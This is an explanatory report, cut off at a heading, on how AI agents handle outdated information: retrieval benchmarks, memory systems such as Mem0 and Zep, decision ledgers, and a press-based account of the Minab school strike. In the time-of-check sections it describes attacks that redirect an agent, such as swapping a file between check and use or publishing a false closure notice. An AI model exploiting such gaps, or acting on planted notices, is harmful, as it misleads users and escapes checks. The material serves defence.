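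Part of the difficulty is that a search may return an outdated version of the source. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. A search by similarity of meaning gives both versions almost the same score because they differ in only one number. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, which tracks how the versions of a document are related. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

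Sources also conflict for reasons other than age. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes outdated information from misinformation and from differences of opinion, because each calls for a different kind of answer. Prompting models to consider the kind of conflict before answering improved their responses, but they still made many errors.

The agent's software can resolve some conflicts before they reach the model. If it holds two copies of the government's register, it can discard the older one unless the question is about the past. If the register disagrees with a news article, the register should normally take precedence, even if the article is newer. If two secondary sources disagree, the agent should check the authoritative source again.

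### Knowing that the check itself is current

Consulting the right registry doesn't help if the agent reads an old copy of it. Crossref used to offer the Retraction Watch data through an experimental service, and its *Retraction Watch data in Labs* warns that anyone still using that service will get outdated results. A developer can detect an old copy by checking its newest entry. Retraction Watch updates the data every working day, so a copy with nothing from the past month is almost certainly out of date. The developer can also look up a paper that a journal is known to have retracted last week.

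These tests catch accidents, but an attacker might supply an old copy on purpose. For example, an attacker who controls a software update server can keep offering last year's version with its known security holes. The old version still has a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature shows who published the software but not whether a newer version exists.

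The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, guards against outdated information with signed statements that expire. The publisher regularly signs a small file that identifies the current list of software and has an expiry time, often a day or so ahead. A program looking for updates rejects the file if it has expired. It also remembers the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower.

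Suppose the government did the same with its register. At 11:50 it signs a statement that version 412, which lists Adler, is current, and sets it to expire at 12:50. Brandt's appointment at noon creates version 413. A faulty cache or an attacker could still serve the old version as current for 50 minutes, but after that the agent would reject it. A shorter expiry time would shorten this period but also make the register unusable sooner if the signing system failed. The agent's clock also has to be right.

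Few of the sources agents consult publish statements like this. An ordinary secure web connection confirms which website sent a page, but not that the page is up to date.

### When the authority cannot be reached

A check can confirm the claim, contradict it or fail. A failed check does not change the verification time, and the agent has to decide whether to proceed, warn the user or stop.

Browser makers have had to choose whether to load a page when they can't confirm that its certificate is still valid. A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to its encryption key, and the issuer can revoke it before it expires if someone steals the key. For years, many browsers checked with the issuer but loaded the page anyway if they got no response. Refusing would have made thousands of websites unreachable whenever an issuer's server was down. But an attacker who can impersonate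 a website can often block the check too, so it tended to fail when it was most needed. One remedy is for the website to send a recent signed statement from the issuer along with its certificate. Another is to use certificates that last only a few days, which limits the harm even if no revocation notice arrives.

For an agent, the rule for deciding when to fetch can be adapted. It should stop and try again later when

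chance that the fact has changed × loss from being wrong > cost of waiting

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $20,000 invoice and can't reach the supplier's record of its bank details. If there is a 0.5% chance that the stored details are out of date and the money would be lost, the expected loss is $100, so the agent should wait if waiting costs only a $5 late fee. With the conference invitation, the expected loss was under seven cents, and the agent could reasonably send it if waiting would cause any real inconvenience. A warning is useful between these extremes, but only if someone will read it before the action takes effect, so an agent working alone overnight has to either proceed or stop.

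The chance in this rule should usually be higher after a failed check than the fact's age suggests, because the failure and the change may have the same cause. A shop may have removed a product's page because it no longer sells the product, and a company's website may be down because the company has closed. Some publishers have deleted retracted papers. Under a draft of Crossref's rules, members should not do this and should keep a page explaining what happened. If a paper's DOI leads to a "not found" error, the agent should therefore look for a retraction before it relies on a saved copy.

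## Outdated facts in an agent's memory

Agents save facts from one session for use in later ones. If an agent noted on Monday that Adler was transport minister and on Tuesday that Brandt was, its memory may contain both notes. A user who asks on Friday who the minister is may then get either name, even though the agent has already looked up the right one.

### How agents store and find facts

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works only from its training and its context. The context is the text the model receives for the current task, and it has a maximum length. A memory system is software that stores information outside the model and later adds some of it to the context.

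*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) modelled such a system on a computer's working memory and disk. A short block of key facts about the user stays in the context, while databases hold the full message history and longer notes. The model uses tool calls to search the databases and rewrite its own notes. When the context is about 70% full, the software sends the model a warning so that it can save anything important before older messages are removed from the context.

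*Supersede* (2026) reports that consumer assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use background processes that rewrite stored information about users to keep it current. OpenAI's system succeeds 75.1% of the time on the company's own test of updating outdated information, up from 9.4% in 2024. Google warns that updates to a Gemini user's profile can lag by days.

A large memory doesn't fit in the context, so the software retrieves only the notes that seem relevant, usually by comparing embeddings. This comparison measures what a note is about, so the question "Who is the transport minister?" matches the note naming Adler about as well as the one naming Brandt, and small differences in wording determine which comes first.

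*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. The benchmark contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices, with each version written as a sentence. The final tests used 468 of these facts. A search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and a standard keyword search did so for 59%.

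### When the model receives both versions

Retrieving the current version of a fact is not enough if the outdated version comes with it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers were newer. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, they replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact.

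Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. With the outdated version present, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated value.

The invented updates probably made this test harder than ordinary use. One question pairs an older, correct statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* with a newer, false statement that Thomas Kyd wrote it. The models may have chosen the older value because they had learned it in training.

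In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. Their simulated agents used tools for customer support, IT operations and personal scheduling. In the hardest tasks, a user set a value, such as a refund amount, in one session and changed it in a later one. The agent then had to use the latest value in a tool call. With GPT-4.1 mini and retrieval by embeddings, the agent retrieved notes containing the correct current value in 55 cases but failed to act on it in 25 of them (45%).

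The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the automatic scoring missed some values that the agent used in a different format. In the records, agents picked the old value, averaged the two values or asked the user which was right. Asking is not really a failure when two undated notes disagree.

Performance also varied widely from run to run. In the customer support tasks with changed facts, three runs of the same setup succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time. Across three models and three domains, success with embedding retrieval ranged from 30% to 95%. The range was 80% to 100% when a model rewrote a running summary after each session, and 70% to 100% with a fact store that replaced old values. Both methods remove the old value before anyone asks a question. Combining the fact store with retrieval did worse than the fact store alone, because retrieval brought the old values back.

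The difference persisted with newer models. In a smaller test on the customer support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with embedding retrieval and every time with the summary or the fact store. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed even when it had the complete transcripts. It quoted the agreed refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new amount was the user's word. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, so a model that fails to act on a memory has not necessarily overlooked it.

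### Showing dates and changing the order

A cheap remedy is to retrieve the notes as before and put the newest first. Murshed compared this with overwriting old entries, and had a model answer from the first five notes that each method returned. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
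| Ranking by similarity | 46% | 56% | 96% |
| Newest of the top two moved to first place | 93% | 33% | 96% |
| Overwriting entries that name the same subject | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Moving the newest note to the top doubled the retrieval score but made the answers worse. The outdated notes were still in the context, and this model seems to favour whatever it reads last. When Murshed reversed the order, putting the newest note last, the method improved the answers. GLM-4.6, a larger model, improved slightly even with the newest note first. A developer who measured only whether the right note came first would have missed the drop in answer quality.

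Showing the year of each note nearly eliminated the errors in Murshed's test. This seems to conflict with Poikarayil and colleagues' results, since their models were also given the order of the statements. But Murshed used real facts and mostly models larger than Qwen2.5-7B, so those models were less likely to reject the newer value. Dates are always worth including, although a small model may ignore them when the new value looks wrong.

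Reordering also becomes less reliable as a fact accumulates versions. For facts with three or more versions, the current one came first only 53% of the time, because it was often not one of the two notes the method compared.

### Changes that nobody states

Users rarely say when an old fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an agent planning next week's commute should no longer suggest it.

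The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which a model wrote and human experts revised. In half, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg. The researchers buried the messages in long conversation histories and asked three questions about each scenario:

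- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride
- an ordinary request that mentions neither message, such as a commute plan

In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same thing and the second for knock-on changes.

| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
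|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
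| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, some models recognised that a fact had changed, but even these usually went along with a request that assumed the old fact. The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o mini, and most did no better than that model alone.

LightMem's records show that when a message changed a stored fact, the system found the old entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and for direct questions the old one came first 88% of the time.

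CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, checks how each new message affects the facts it has already stored. It sorts facts into categories, such as health and commuting, and searches the categories that the message could affect. A model then classifies each old entry as one to keep active, mark as historical, update with a new value or treat as unknown. If a user's request assumes that an inactive entry still holds, the system rejects that assumption. On ordinary requests, CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no memory system and read the message history instead.

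Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. But the user might be on holiday, so it would be sensible for the agent to ask, since silently deleting the address could introduce an error.

### Letting the model edit its memory

MemGPT leaves all updating to the model's judgement. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a more structured procedure, which runs after each exchange between a user and an assistant:

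1. A model extracts facts worth keeping, such as "Brandt is transport minister".
2. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in memory.
3. The model compares the new fact with them and chooses one of four operations. It can add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.
4. The software carries out the operation.

In April 2026 Mem0 dropped its update and delete operations. The current system only adds facts, and it calls a model once instead of twice. According to Mem0's documentation, it stores a new fact beside the old one and relies on retrieval to rank current information first. The company reports that scores rose from 71.4 to 91.6 on one general test of conversational memory and from 67.8 to 93.4 on another. Much of what those tests cover doesn't involve changed facts, and an outdated entry does no harm when the question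 is about the past.

Murshed found that neither the old nor the new open-source version was clearly better at handling changed facts. The older one did better when every statement gave the subject's full name, but worse when later statements often used a short form. The study also covered LangMem, which updates entries in place, and ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt. ERASE finds the five stored entries closest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, keeps old entries and gives them end dates. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B answering questions about 150 facts from what each system retrieved. The last column gives the results when later statements often used short forms of names.

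| System | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 57% | 43% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 (only adds) | 63% | 58% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 (adds, updates and deletes) | 72% | 50% |
| LangMem, updated by Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 60% |
| LangMem, updated by GLM-4.6 | 61% | 41% |
| ERASE, updated by Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 81% |
| ERASE, updated by GLM-4.6 | 98% | 81% |
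| Graphiti, default search | 59% | 43% |
| Graphiti, entries without an end date first | 89% | 77% |

The results depend heavily on the model that does the editing. With GLM-4.6, ERASE was nearly perfect on full names. With the smaller model, it also deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and searches returned no version of 13% of the facts. LangMem did worse with GLM-4.6 than with the smaller model, because GLM-4.6 merged versions of a fact into short histories that the answering model then misread. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test used only 150 facts and one answering model.

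### Keeping old entries with an end date

An agent that deletes old entries cannot undo a mistaken update or answer questions about the past, such as who was minister on Monday. Zep therefore keeps every version and records when each one was true, like the two-date databases described earlier.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that keeps four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system stored it and when the system retired it. Suppose the memory contains "Adler is transport minister", with a start date of 2 March and no end date. On Tuesday at 15:00 the agent adds that Brandt took over at noon. A model compares the new fact with related entries and detects the contradiction. The software then sets the end of Adler's term to the start of Brandt's, Tuesday 12:00, and records 15:00 as the time it retired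 Adler's entry.

End dates on stored facts help only if the search uses them. In Murshed's test, Graphiti correctly retired 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search ignored the end dates and returned old entries alongside current ones. Listing current entries first raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 89% without changing the stored data.

### Recognising that two entries concern the same fact

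Before software overwrites an entry or gives it an end date, it has to determine that the new entry replaces the old one. Similar wording doesn't reliably show this. "Brandt now runs the transport ministry" replaces "Adler is transport minister", although the two sentences have different subjects and few words in common. "Adler chairs the rail committee" looks more like the old entry but is a separate fact. Some facts also have more than one correct value at a time. If Brandt is both transport minister and energy minister, a memory that stores only one office per person will lose one of them.

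Murshed measured how much this step matters by comparing several ways of matching entries. In each case, a new entry overwrote the one it matched. At first, every sentence contained the subject's full name, such as Marcelo Ebrard. Murshed then shortened the name in later sentences, for example to "Ebrard", wherever a plausible short form existed. The table shows the share of questions for which the current version came first.

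| How the software matches entries | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning above a threshold | 86% | 51% |
| Exact match of the full name | 97% | 17% |
| Approximate match of the spelling | 97% | 71% |
| A list of every short form | 97% | 78% |
| Perfect matching, using the benchmark's labels | 98% | 83% |

Exact matching looked nearly perfect at first because Murshed's sentences repeated the same names, which people seldom do in conversation. Similarity matching, which many memory systems use, scored 35 points lower without the full names.

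Even perfect matching reached only 83%, because the software still searched by similarity when a question arrived, and the question contained the full name while the surviving entry often didn't. Applying the approximate spelling match to the question as well raised that method's score from 71% to 83%, and doing the same with the list of short forms raised its score from 78% to 91%. Neither change requires additional model calls. A developer can get the same benefit by giving each person, company or office a fixed identifier and using it to look up both new facts and questions.

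The conditions were favourable, however, because the questions always gave the full name and the list of possible subjects contained only the 468 that the test asked about. When Murshed enlarged the list to 2,995 subjects, the approximate match for stored entries fell from 11 to 29 points behind perfect matching. Nicknames, pronouns and shared surnames would make real conversations harder still.

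### Leaving the choice to a fixed rule

Once software has the entries about a fact, it can pick the newest with simple arithmetic. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, argue that this choice should not be left to a model. They used a task from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) in which every fact has a serial number and systems are told that larger numbers are newer. The best published system answered only 54% of the simple questions correctly, while Mem0 answered 18% and Zep 7%.

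Their method divides the work. Suppose the memory contains these entries:

```
12  Adler is transport minister
31  Adler opened the northern line
58  Brandt is transport minister
```

Asked "Who is the transport minister?", a model lists the entries that answer the question as (12, Adler) and (58, Brandt). An ordinary line of code then selects the entry with the largest number and returns "Brandt". The method scored 78.0% with GPT-4o mini and 94.8% with GPT-4o. With the same model and the same retrieved text, it scored 10.8 points higher on average than leaving the whole answer to the model, and 21 points higher with the longest memory.

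That comparison also changed the prompt and the output format, so it does not show that the line of code made the difference. A later test kept the extraction step and changed only whether a model or code picked the newest candidate. Code was 2 points better on average and no better with the longest memory. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model list the candidates before the newest was picked. Code is still the better choice for the last step because it takes almost no compute and a developer can check it, but the difficult part is deciding which entries concern the same fact, and the model still does that.

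The rule also suits only some questions. Because it returns only the newest entry, it can't answer "How often has the minister changed this year?", which requires all the entries. On 45 questions about updated information in ordinary conversations, where dates replaced the serial numbers, the rule produced 26 correct answers and the model's own judgement produced 29, a difference too small to show that either is better.

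### When the latest entry repeats older information

A rule that picks the latest entry assumes that information arrives in the order events happened. Suppose the agent checks the register on Tuesday at 15:00 and stores Brandt's name. On Wednesday, while researching rail fares, it reads the blog post that copied Monday's newspaper article and stores Adler's name.

| Entry | Stored | Source date | Verification time |
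|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt, from the register | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 12:00 | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Adler, from the blog post | Wednesday 10:00 | Wednesday 09:00 | Monday 16:00 |

The latest entry names Adler, and as before, only the verification time is evidence for Brandt. If the memory overwrites old entries, Brandt's name is gone, and the agent will find only the wrong entry in later sessions.

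Murshed simulated such late reports by having the newest version of some facts arrive before the version it replaced. With no late reports, overwriting by exact name put the current version first for 97% of the questions. This fell to 87% when a tenth of the facts were affected and 49% when half were. Overwriting only when the new entry had a later date kept the score at 97%. But when Murshed scrambled the dates instead of the order of arrival, the score for that rule fell to 49%, while the score for plain overwriting didn't change. Plain overwriting therefore depends on the order of arrival and the other rule on the dates, both of which are misleading for the blog post.

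The software should therefore compare verification times. The agent would probably have to record the blog post's verification time as unknown, and an entry with an unknown time should not replace one that the agent confirmed at the source. But if the agent last checked the register in October and a blog post in March names a third minister, the post may well reflect a real change, so the agent should check the register again.

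An agent's memory can keep two conflicting entries and mark them as disputed until someone establishes which is right. *MoM* (2026) tested this with 140 pairs of reports that placed an object in different locations, with nothing to show which report was newer or more reliable. A later check revealed the true location. The system that recorded the dispute mentioned it in every answer before the check and gave the right location in 97.9% of cases afterwards, compared with 57.1% for a memory that kept all the reports and 39.3% for Graphiti, which usually retired one of the two reports on arrival.

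*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a memory that several agents write to, using fixed rules instead of a model. Compared with always keeping the latest entry, the rules reduced the rate of incorrect overwrites by 67.8% in a question-answering test and 45.3% in a simulated shared memory. They left more cases undecided, and an agent would have to check those against the authoritative source.

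## When information changes between a decision and its execution

Many of an agent's decisions take effect later, so a decision that was correct when made can be wrong when carried out. A conference invitation correctly addressed to Adler at 11:55 on Tuesday would have been wrong by the time it was sent at 18:00.

Merimi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example. At 13:05 a user asks an assistant for a restaurant for 20:30, and the assistant picks Lovage Corner, the best-rated one within walking distance. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at a substation, which will leave the restaurant's district without power from 19:50 until after midnight. No search at 13:05 could have found this notice, because the operator had not yet published it.

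### The limit on what a fresh check can achieve

Evidence ages during two gaps, one from verification to decision and one from decision to execution. Under the constant-rate model that caches use, a fact survives a time t unchanged with probability e^(−λt), so the chance that it is unchanged at execution is

e^(−λ × gap before decision) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

Checking the fact at the moment of deciding reduces the gap before the decision to zero, which makes the first factor 1. It can't be larger than 1, so however fresh the evidence is,

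chance that the fact still holds at execution ≤ e^(−λ × execution gap)

For a fact that changes every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. If the agent acts five hours after deciding, the limit is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The table gives the chance for other delays.

| Age of the evidence at the decision | Agent acts at once | Agent acts 1 hour later | Agent acts 5 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just verified | 100% | 90% | 61% |
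| 2 hours | 82% | 74% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Most plans depend on several facts. If these change independently, their rates of change add, and the limit becomes e^(−execution gap × sum of the rates). Suppose a trip in 30 days depends on six facts that each change once a year, such as a visa rule and a train timetable. The chance that all six stay the same until departure is again only 61%, although each seems stable.

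The proof treats a fact as false from its first change onwards, so the limit is too low for facts that change back. For example, the mountain road described earlier is open about 90% of the time, but the formula would give a limit of 4% for a trip 30 days away.

An agent can raise the limit by deciding later, if the task allows it. Otherwise, after deciding, it has to learn of changes before its revision deadline, the last moment it can still change the plan. For the dinner, that deadline was 19:00.

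### A ledger of open decisions

Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger, a stored list of choices the agent has made but not yet carried out. Each entry contains the chosen option and its alternatives, the evidence for the choice, the time of the action and the revision deadline. Each entry also has a file of background facts the agent came across while deciding. For the dinner, these include the district's local nickname and the substation that supplies it, along with many irrelevant details, such as which tram stops there.

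1. When the agent decides, a model reads the entry and writes three to eight watch conditions, which describe events that would spoil the plan. One for the dinner might be "The Gorran substation loses power on Tuesday evening". The model has to name everything the activity depends on, including other names for it, and leave out what the user doesn't need. A user who walks to dinner doesn't need the tram.
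2. When a news item appears, software compares its text with every open entry and attaches it to the three that match best. This step uses no model.
3. At the revision deadline, the model reads the entry with the attached items and keeps or changes the choice. If no items have arrived, the choice stands and the software doesn't call the model.

This resembles cache invalidation, except that the agent's own software tracks the dependencies, so the grid operator doesn't need to know about the dinner plans that rely on its data.

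### How well the ledger worked in tests

The researchers tested the ledger on invented notices and invented decisions about activities such as dinners, train journeys and hikes. One test had 75 decisions, with an average of 128 notices appearing while each decision was open. Some notices were decoys about places with similar names, and others concerned disruptions that began after the activity.

With no later notices, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3-235B all scored 36%. This score doesn't measure the models' abilities, because the original choice stood in every case and was right for 27 of the 75 decisions. When the software delivered only notices that contained the chosen option's name, the scores rose to 72% or 73%. When it matched notices by keyword against the user's request and the evidence, the scores rose to between 85% and 99%. Keyword matching needed no watch conditions,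 because every important notice named either the option or something in the evidence, such as the restaurant's district.

Searching with three fixed phrases about the option and its district or operator, similar to what an agent might type if it searched again, did about as well (87% to 97%). An agent with only a few open decisions may therefore not need a ledger, as long as it searches again before the deadline.

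The harder test had 128 decisions, half of which should change. In half of those cases, the decisive notice used another name for the district or mentioned only a more distant cause, such as the substation. Keyword matching against the decision's text delivered six of the 16 notices that used another name and two of the 16 that mentioned only a more distant cause.

| What the software delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
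|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Notices matching the decision's text | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Notices matching the text or any background fact | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Notices matching the text or the watch conditions | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Every notice | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Only notices related to the decision, selected using the test's own labels | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

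When the software matched notices against all the background facts, it found every decisive notice but also delivered 89 of the 96 notices planted to match irrelevant facts. With watch conditions, it found 92% of the decisive notices and delivered only 20 of the planted ones. Claude did about equally well either way. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, did better when it saw fewer irrelevant notices, but even its best score was not far above the 50% it would have got by ignoring the news.

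Many of the remaining errors concerned when a change takes effect. The researchers gave the models only related notices and looked at the decisions that should stand. In 16 cases, the disruption would end before the activity began, and Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned all 16 plans. In another 16, the disruption would start only after the activity, and Qwen3-235B kept five plans while Ministral 8B kept none. Claude kept every plan in both groups.

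Software can compare these times itself. In the 75-decision test, a rule that dropped notices of disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85% to 92%, although this difference could be due to chance. The rule read only start times, so it could not drop notices of disruptions that ended too early to matter.

All the data are synthetic. The notices are short and state exact times, whereas real news is often vague about both the place and the hour. The researchers also chose how many decisions should change, and that share strongly affects whether later news helps. They write accuracy as

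A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

where π is the share of decisions that should change and K is the share of the others that the model keeps. The chance that decisive news arrives is ρ, and S and L are the chances that the model switches with and without it. Suppose only 5% of decisions should change, the model makes every one of those changes, and it wrongly abandons 10% of the rest. Accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 90.5%, which is worse than the 95% from ignoring all news. A real stream might contain fewer misleading notices, and missing a power cut may be worse than changing restaurants needlessly, but a developer should measure both kinds of error before letting an agent revise its plans.

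The ledger also accepts any incoming news without verification. Someone could redirect an agent's bookings by publishing a false closure notice, so the agent should check an important change with its source before acting on it.

### When the gap lasts only seconds

Security researchers call the short-interval version of this problem time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after it has changed. For example, an agent reads a configuration file, finds it harmless, and then runs a program that loads it. If an attacker swaps the file after the agent reads it and before the program loads it, the program loads the attacker's version.

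If a fact changes at random every ten hours on average, the constant-rate formula gives about a 0.006% chance of a change in a two-second gap. This understates the risk when an attacker can time the change to fall within that gap.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. In 56 of them, a later tool call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. The researchers then tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

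- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tool calls into one operation cut the average gap between them in Slack from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that the researchers manually judged 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. The count may have come from the monitor, which would then have missed most of the vulnerable plans. The study also measured opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks. Fusing was the most effective defence, but it suits only steps that the model doesn't need to reason between. For example,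 an agent that must read an email before deciding whom to pay can't combine the two steps.

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. After an agent plans a click, the page can change before the agent clicks.

### Checking again and conditional writes

The simplest defence is to repeat the check immediately before acting. The agent's software can fetch the government's register just before it sends the invitation, and stop if the name differs from the one the agent chose. If a person must approve the action, the check should come after they approve, since they may take hours to reply.

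A short gap remains even then. A conditional write closes it by having the service that stores the data make the comparison. Suppose an agent reads a conference hall's booking record at 15:00, when the evening is free and the record has the version identifier "v7". At 15:01 someone else books the evening, which creates version "v8". At 15:02 the agent sends its own booking with a condition:

```
PUT /halls/2/bookings
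If-Match: "v7"
```

In HTTP, an agent can use the `If-Match` header to ask the server to change a record only if it still has the ETag the agent read, the same identifier that caches use for revalidation. If the agent read "v7" and another booking has since changed the record to "v8", the server changes nothing and replies with status code 412, "Precondition Failed". Without the condition, the agent might have overwritten the other booking. Databases offer the same protection when a program updates a row only where the version number is still 7. Both the server and the database have to compare and write in a single step, so that nobody can change the record in between.

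After a failed write, the agent has to read the new version and decide again. If its software simply resent the booking with "v8", it would erase the other booking.

Making a write conditional on the record's version can be stricter than necessary, because any edit to the record, even a corrected typo, blocks the write. It is sometimes better to set a condition on the value itself, for example by buying a ticket only if it costs at most 120 euros. Some services also let a customer hold a seat or a room for a few minutes, which works like a lease.

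Conditional writes protect only data that the same service controls. A mail server can't make sending an invitation conditional on the government's register, so when an action spans two systems, the agent has to check the data just before acting and accept that it could still change in the short gap between the check and the action.

### Minab: old evidence at the time of the decision

Neither defence helps if the record itself is out of date. Press reports suggest this happened when a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System to help select targets. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to preliminary military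 findings, the United States was responsible and outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had long divided the school from the military area, but US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays this account from Bloomberg, which based it on officials familiar with the investigation. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US officials in press reports summarised by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*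 (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Reports in September added that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and, according to CCTV, had expected it to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

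*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, so the details still come mainly from what officials have told reporters.

If these accounts are right, the record was more than seven years out of date when the military chose the target, because satellite images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Rereading the database just before the launch would have returned the same entry, so a check for changes would have passed. Only new evidence from outside the database could have exposed the error. Reviewers could have compared current satellite images with older ones, and Semafor notes that without this comparison they had little reason to doubt the target. The analyst's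 note could also have stopped the strike if any system had passed it to the people choosing targets.

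## Showing users how old the information is

Users seldom know how old a page is, even when the agent's software has that information. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues tested search services from four vendors and consumer apps from ten. None showed users when it had retrieved the page behind an answer, or whether that page was a stored copy.

### What users can see now

The ten apps were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot. The researchers used free accounts, so paid versions may differ, and vendors often change their apps. An answer may still mention a date because the model found one in the page's text or the user asked for one. But this is usually the date of an article or event, and the model decides whether to include it.

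A user who wants to know more has to open the source, and few people do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of cases. The link also opens the live page, which may no longer match the copy the agent read. If a shop has since changed a price, a user who clicks will see the new one and may conclude that the model misread the page.

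Most vendors don't give developers the retrieval time, so developers often have little to show users. Anthropic does, and it also requires developers who show its output directly to users to include citations to the original source. Its guide doesn't require them to show the retrieval time, so users may not see how old the copy is.

### Outdated answers about the news

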